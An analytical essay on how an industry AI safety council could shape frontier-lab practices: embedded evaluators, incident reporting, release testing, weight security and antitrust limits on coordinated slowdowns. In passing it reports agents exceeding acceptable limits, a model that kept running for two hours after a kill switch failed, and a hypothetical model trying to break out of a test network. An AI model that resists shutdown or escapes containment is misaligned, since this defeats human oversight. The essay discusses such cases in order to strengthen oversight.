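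Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, and METR may criticise the redactions in public. METR's November reports came from a separate project that began earlier in the year, so they do not show what the embedded team can achieve.

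Publicity may have improved the terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR published the conditions it thought developers should accept, such as private interviews with staff. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The timing is consistent with publicity having helped, but Anthropic might have softened its position anyway as the talks went on.

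OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over the company but is still part of the organisation under review.

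Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six embedded at OpenAI with access to agreed subjects. OpenAI selects the employees the team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee tells the team something important, the team can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

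Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment, because the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers. He also noticed that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* linked the plan to the White House Accord and left out Altman's pledge. The Accord asks for less, so a company that measures itself against it can claim to have done everything it promised.

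The original pledge came 17 days before the Accord, so the Accord cannot have prompted it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI probably did not prompt the agreements either. The state sued on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced them, but Transluce had described its own agreement three days before. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. ITPro describes this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, but the sentence it quotes is not quite that. Mowshowitz believes nobody forced OpenAI to act.

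The evaluators could change more than the record so far suggests, because they will see training runs and internal tests while staff can still act on the findings. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

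## Which practices an AI safety council could and could not change

The evidence from other industries suggests asking four questions about any practice that a council might want to change:

- Can an outsider observe it?
- Can somebody write the requirement in advance, before knowing what the next model will be like?
- Does complying cost the company less than failing?
- Can one company comply without losing to its rivals?

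As the compliance formula showed, a large penalty won't help if an inspector can't tell whether a company complied, and a company that loses by complying has a reason to break even a clear rule.

The table assumes that membership in the council is voluntary, that the council can't punish its members, and that its inspectors have roughly the access that METR's embedded team has at Anthropic. The answers in the table and the predictions below about what a council could achieve are all inferences from other industries and from what AI companies have done so far.

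| Practice | Can an outsider observe it? | Can the rule be written in advance? | Does complying cost less than failing? | Can one company comply alone? | What a council could probably change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A lot, but mainly the documents |
| Testing before release | Yes, with access to models and records | Partly, because tests date quickly | Yes, unless a result delays the launch | Yes, if testing is quick | When and how thoroughly staff test |
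| Incident reporting | Only with access to logs | Yes, for clearly defined events | Not for embarrassing incidents | Partly | Warnings shared between companies |
| Protection of model weights | Yes, if security experts inspect | Yes, for basic measures | Yes for ordinary theft, perhaps not for attacks by states | Mostly | Basic security |
| Use of models inside the company | Only from inside | Partly | Often not | Partly | Monitoring and isolation |
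| Decision to release | The release, but not the reasons | Only for clear test failures | Often not | Often not | Little |
| Use of AI to develop AI | Only from inside | Partly | No | No | Record-keeping |
| Overall pace of development | Partly | Poorly | No | No | Almost nothing |

### Practices within reach

Safety reporting is the easiest practice for a council to change, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report and the council can list in advance what it must cover. Getting honest reports is harder. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies' risk reports have often revealed things that embarrassed them, but he does not know how to specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and has another as its own policy. A council could reduce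 gaming by checking a random sample of each report's claims against the company's records.

A company may benefit from adopting a safety practice before its competitors. Amodei says that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but companies compete for a small number of researchers, and comparable reports would help those researchers choose between them.

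The large developers already test their models before release, so a council would mostly affect which version they test, how early, and whether outsiders are involved. It could not force a member to take part. In September Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls a first for a major model. If Anthropic had accepted a council standard requiring such testing, refusing might have been more awkward because it would have been a breach rather than a private choice.

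Companies could also test one another's models. Elon Musk proposed doing this before release, and Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models. A rival has little reason to overlook faults, unlike an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. But the proposed agreement covers only models already on sale, so testing would come too late to affect a launch. A company would probably be reluctant to show a competitor its unreleased model, which is a good reason to have independent inspectors.

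The main difficulty with incident reporting is deciding what counts. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites. If companies had to describe every incident in detail, nobody would read most of the reports. If they had to report only "serious" ones, each company would decide what was serious. A council could instead list specific events that companies must report, such as any shutdown that takes longer than ten minutes. That rule would cover the incident on 20 September, when an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand, and nobody would have to judge how dangerous the incident was.

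Public reporting can also make the wrong company look more dangerous. A company that reports 500 incidents may just monitor its agents better than one that reports five. A council could share the details privately among members, as nuclear plants do, and publish only the members' combined total. Inspectors would still have to search each company's logs for unreported incidents.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. A company already has reason to accept good advice about preventing theft, but it has less reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service, because much of the harm from such a theft would fall on other people.

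Anthropic has nevertheless postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began requiring staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports Amodei saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. These are the company's own claims, and no outsider has confirmed how much the work improved security. A council's inspectors could check the restrictions, but they would have to keep any weaknesses confidential to avoid helping thieves.

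### Practices inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see how a company uses its models internally, which tests of finished products cannot show. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The technology writer Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

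Karpf is probably right when the company wants to keep doing what the evaluator criticises, but some internal risks come from inattention. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, and managers who had merely overlooked them might have fixed them without a threat. A council could therefore improve monitoring and the isolation of test computers, but would struggle to stop a company from using a model its engineers found valuable.

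The use of AI to develop AI is even harder for a council to change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait. Mynavi News explains that the wait would give human researchers time to study the new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

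Suppose a company produces a leading model every 120 days. A 14-day wait would take up 12 per cent of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three quarters of it. Staff could keep using the previous model, so the company would not lose all its progress, but it could still fall behind a competitor that did not wait.

It is easier to write a rule that sets the length of a waiting period than one that specifies which work must stop during it. During its 14-day wait, Anthropic still allows safety and security research with models it has judged safe for internal use. But using a model to find errors in training data may make its successor both safer and more capable, and an inspector would have to decide whether that work was allowed. A council could at least require members to record what they used each new model for, which would help a regulator write a better rule later.

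### A failed test two weeks before release

Suppose a council tests a member's new model two weeks before its planned release. The test runs the model 50 times in a simulated office network, and the standard requires that it never try to break out. It tries three times. Engineers need six weeks to repair and retest it, so the launch would be four weeks late. At $20 million a week, the delay would cost the company $80 million.

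The managers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the fault will cause a serious accident after release, which would cost the company $500 million. The company's expected loss is therefore 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. The public might lose far more, but the company's accounts do not include the public's losses.

**The council may only advise.** The company's head of safety receives the finding and asks for a delay. If the repair took ten days, the managers would probably agree. But waiting costs the company $80 million and saves it only $10 million, so they are more likely to release on time, add some monitoring, and reply that the test was unrealistic.

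A company might also ask for another test. A model that tries to break out in 2 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 runs without doing so (0.98⁵⁰). If it takes the whole test three times, it has about a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once. The council would therefore need to limit retests, or count all the runs together, unless the company had changed the model.

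The finding could still matter later if the model caused an accident, because a victim's lawyer might obtain the council's letter and use it to show that the company had known about the fault. A manager who expected this would estimate the possible loss at more than $500 million.

The council may announce that the model failed, without describing the method in enough detail to help an attacker. If the managers expect to lose $50 million in orders as a result, the total expected cost of releasing the model is $60 million, and they still release it. If a large customer refuses to buy any model that has failed, the loss might be $200 million, and they delay the release.

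So publishing the failure works here only if customers learn of it in time and care enough. The company would have a strong reason to dispute the wording or ask the council to delay the announcement until after the launch, and a council that feared losing a member might agree. The council could protect itself by fixing the publication date in the membership contract, before anybody knew which model would fail.

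**The council reports to a state that can block release.** If the law lists failure of this test as a ground for blocking, the regulator forbids the release until the model passes. The company can no longer choose to save $80 million, so it starts the repair at once, unless it can persuade a court to suspend the order.

The company might have a good case. If a fault in the simulated network caused the three attempts, the state would have delayed a safe product for nothing. The regulator would therefore need a second evaluator who could repeat the test within days.

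The power to block a release could also change how the company plans later ones. Next time, the managers would probably send the model to the council eight weeks before the launch instead of two, so that a six-week repair would not delay it. But blocking a release would not stop staff from using the faulty model inside the company in the meantime. Amodei's proposed law would let the authorities stop training and internal use too.

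### Agreements on pace and competition law

The overall pace of development is the hardest practice for one company to change, because its rivals gain if it slows down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains 2 and the other gains 10. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 5, even though both would gain 8 by slowing down.

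Many people inside the industry want a way out. More than 1,300 employees of the American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

An agreement would need a measure of pace. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity falls as a model improves, so companies could in principle agree on how fast it may fall. But a limit on perplexity alone would miss gains made after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a company can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer, attempt a task many times or use tools.

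American companies might not be allowed to make the agreement even if they had a good measure. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, but they treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the reason for them. These include plain agreements to limit output, and a promise by several AI companies to release models more slowly could look like one. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

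Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said, as a personal opinion, that he distrusted such requests because AI companies were also asking for new regulations. He described those regulations as barriers that would protect the companies from new competitors.

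Ferguson also seems to see the fast pace of releases that worries Amodei as a good sign. In August, Ferguson, whose agency helps enforce competition law, cited the near-weekly release of new models as evidence of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

The two sides may also disagree about how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei called his waiver narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Ferguson's objection is strongest against a broad exemption, which a few large companies could use to delay products that customers want. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the companies were being cautious or protecting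 their profits.

Much of a council's work probably needs no antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and several antitrust experts noted that US authorities have already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Anthropic has also been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Agreeing on a scale leaves each company free to decide when to release a model.

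A rule barring members from releasing a model that fails a test is riskier. Its purpose is safety, but it could delay products and shut out a smaller rival that cannot afford the test. The council would face less risk if independent experts wrote the test and any company could take it at a reasonable price. A rule that every member must wait 90 days is riskier still, because delay is the agreement's whole purpose.

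A law could require the same wait without this problem, because companies that obey a law are not making a private agreement with one another. But it would not remove Ferguson's worry that large companies had shaped the law to suit themselves. A council that includes consumer groups and small developers would give better advice on such a law than one made up of the companies that stand to gain from it.

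### Companies and users outside the council

A law would also cover companies that refuse to join SAFA, the planned industry body. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". If Meta stayed out of SAFA, a promise by its members would not bind Meta.

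*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, examines 20 ways of controlling AI models after training, including checking who a customer is, filtering a model's answers and cutting off access. For each of four kinds of authority, Ansari rates every control as a "lever" (one of the authority's main tools), "supporting" (helpful but not central), "irrelevant" (not useful to that authority) or "blocked" (unable to operate under it).

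| Who is in charge | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and model marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| One national government | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments together | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| The industry itself | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Ansari calls self-regulation the weakest of the four. The large companies already use most of the 12 supporting controls, so a joint promise would mainly commit them to their current practices. The one lever is letting outsiders read a model's written reasoning, which a company can choose to do without being legally required to. The three blocked controls are technical methods of proving which model ran and what it did, and they need a verifier that outsiders trust.

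The ratings count less against an AI safety council than against a purely industry-run body, because Ansari assumes self-regulation without independent auditors or accredited laboratories and accepts that adding them could raise the three blocked ratings. The paper also leaves out training and barely covers how a company protects its weights. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 controls, but only on how ready the technology was, not on which authority could use it.

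Independent auditors would still not extend a council's reach beyond its members. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a user can retrain the model to remove the safeguards it learned. Filters that run separately on a company's servers can still work after such retraining, but only while people use the model through those servers. Ansari notes that when somebody runs the model on a private computer, there is no shared system through which anyone could monitor it.

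A council could still influence what members do before they publish a model. It could require them to measure how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards, and to judge the model as if the safeguards were already gone. If an open model would be dangerous without its safeguards, the council would learn very little from tests run only with them in place.

The council could also invite cloud companies to join, since Ansari attributes more means of influence to platforms than to any government. Cloud companies could ask for test results before hosting a powerful model, which might extend testing to some developers that had refused to join the council. But if competing cloud companies agreed to turn away the same developer, they could face the competition-law problem again, and the developer could still offer its model for download elsewhere.
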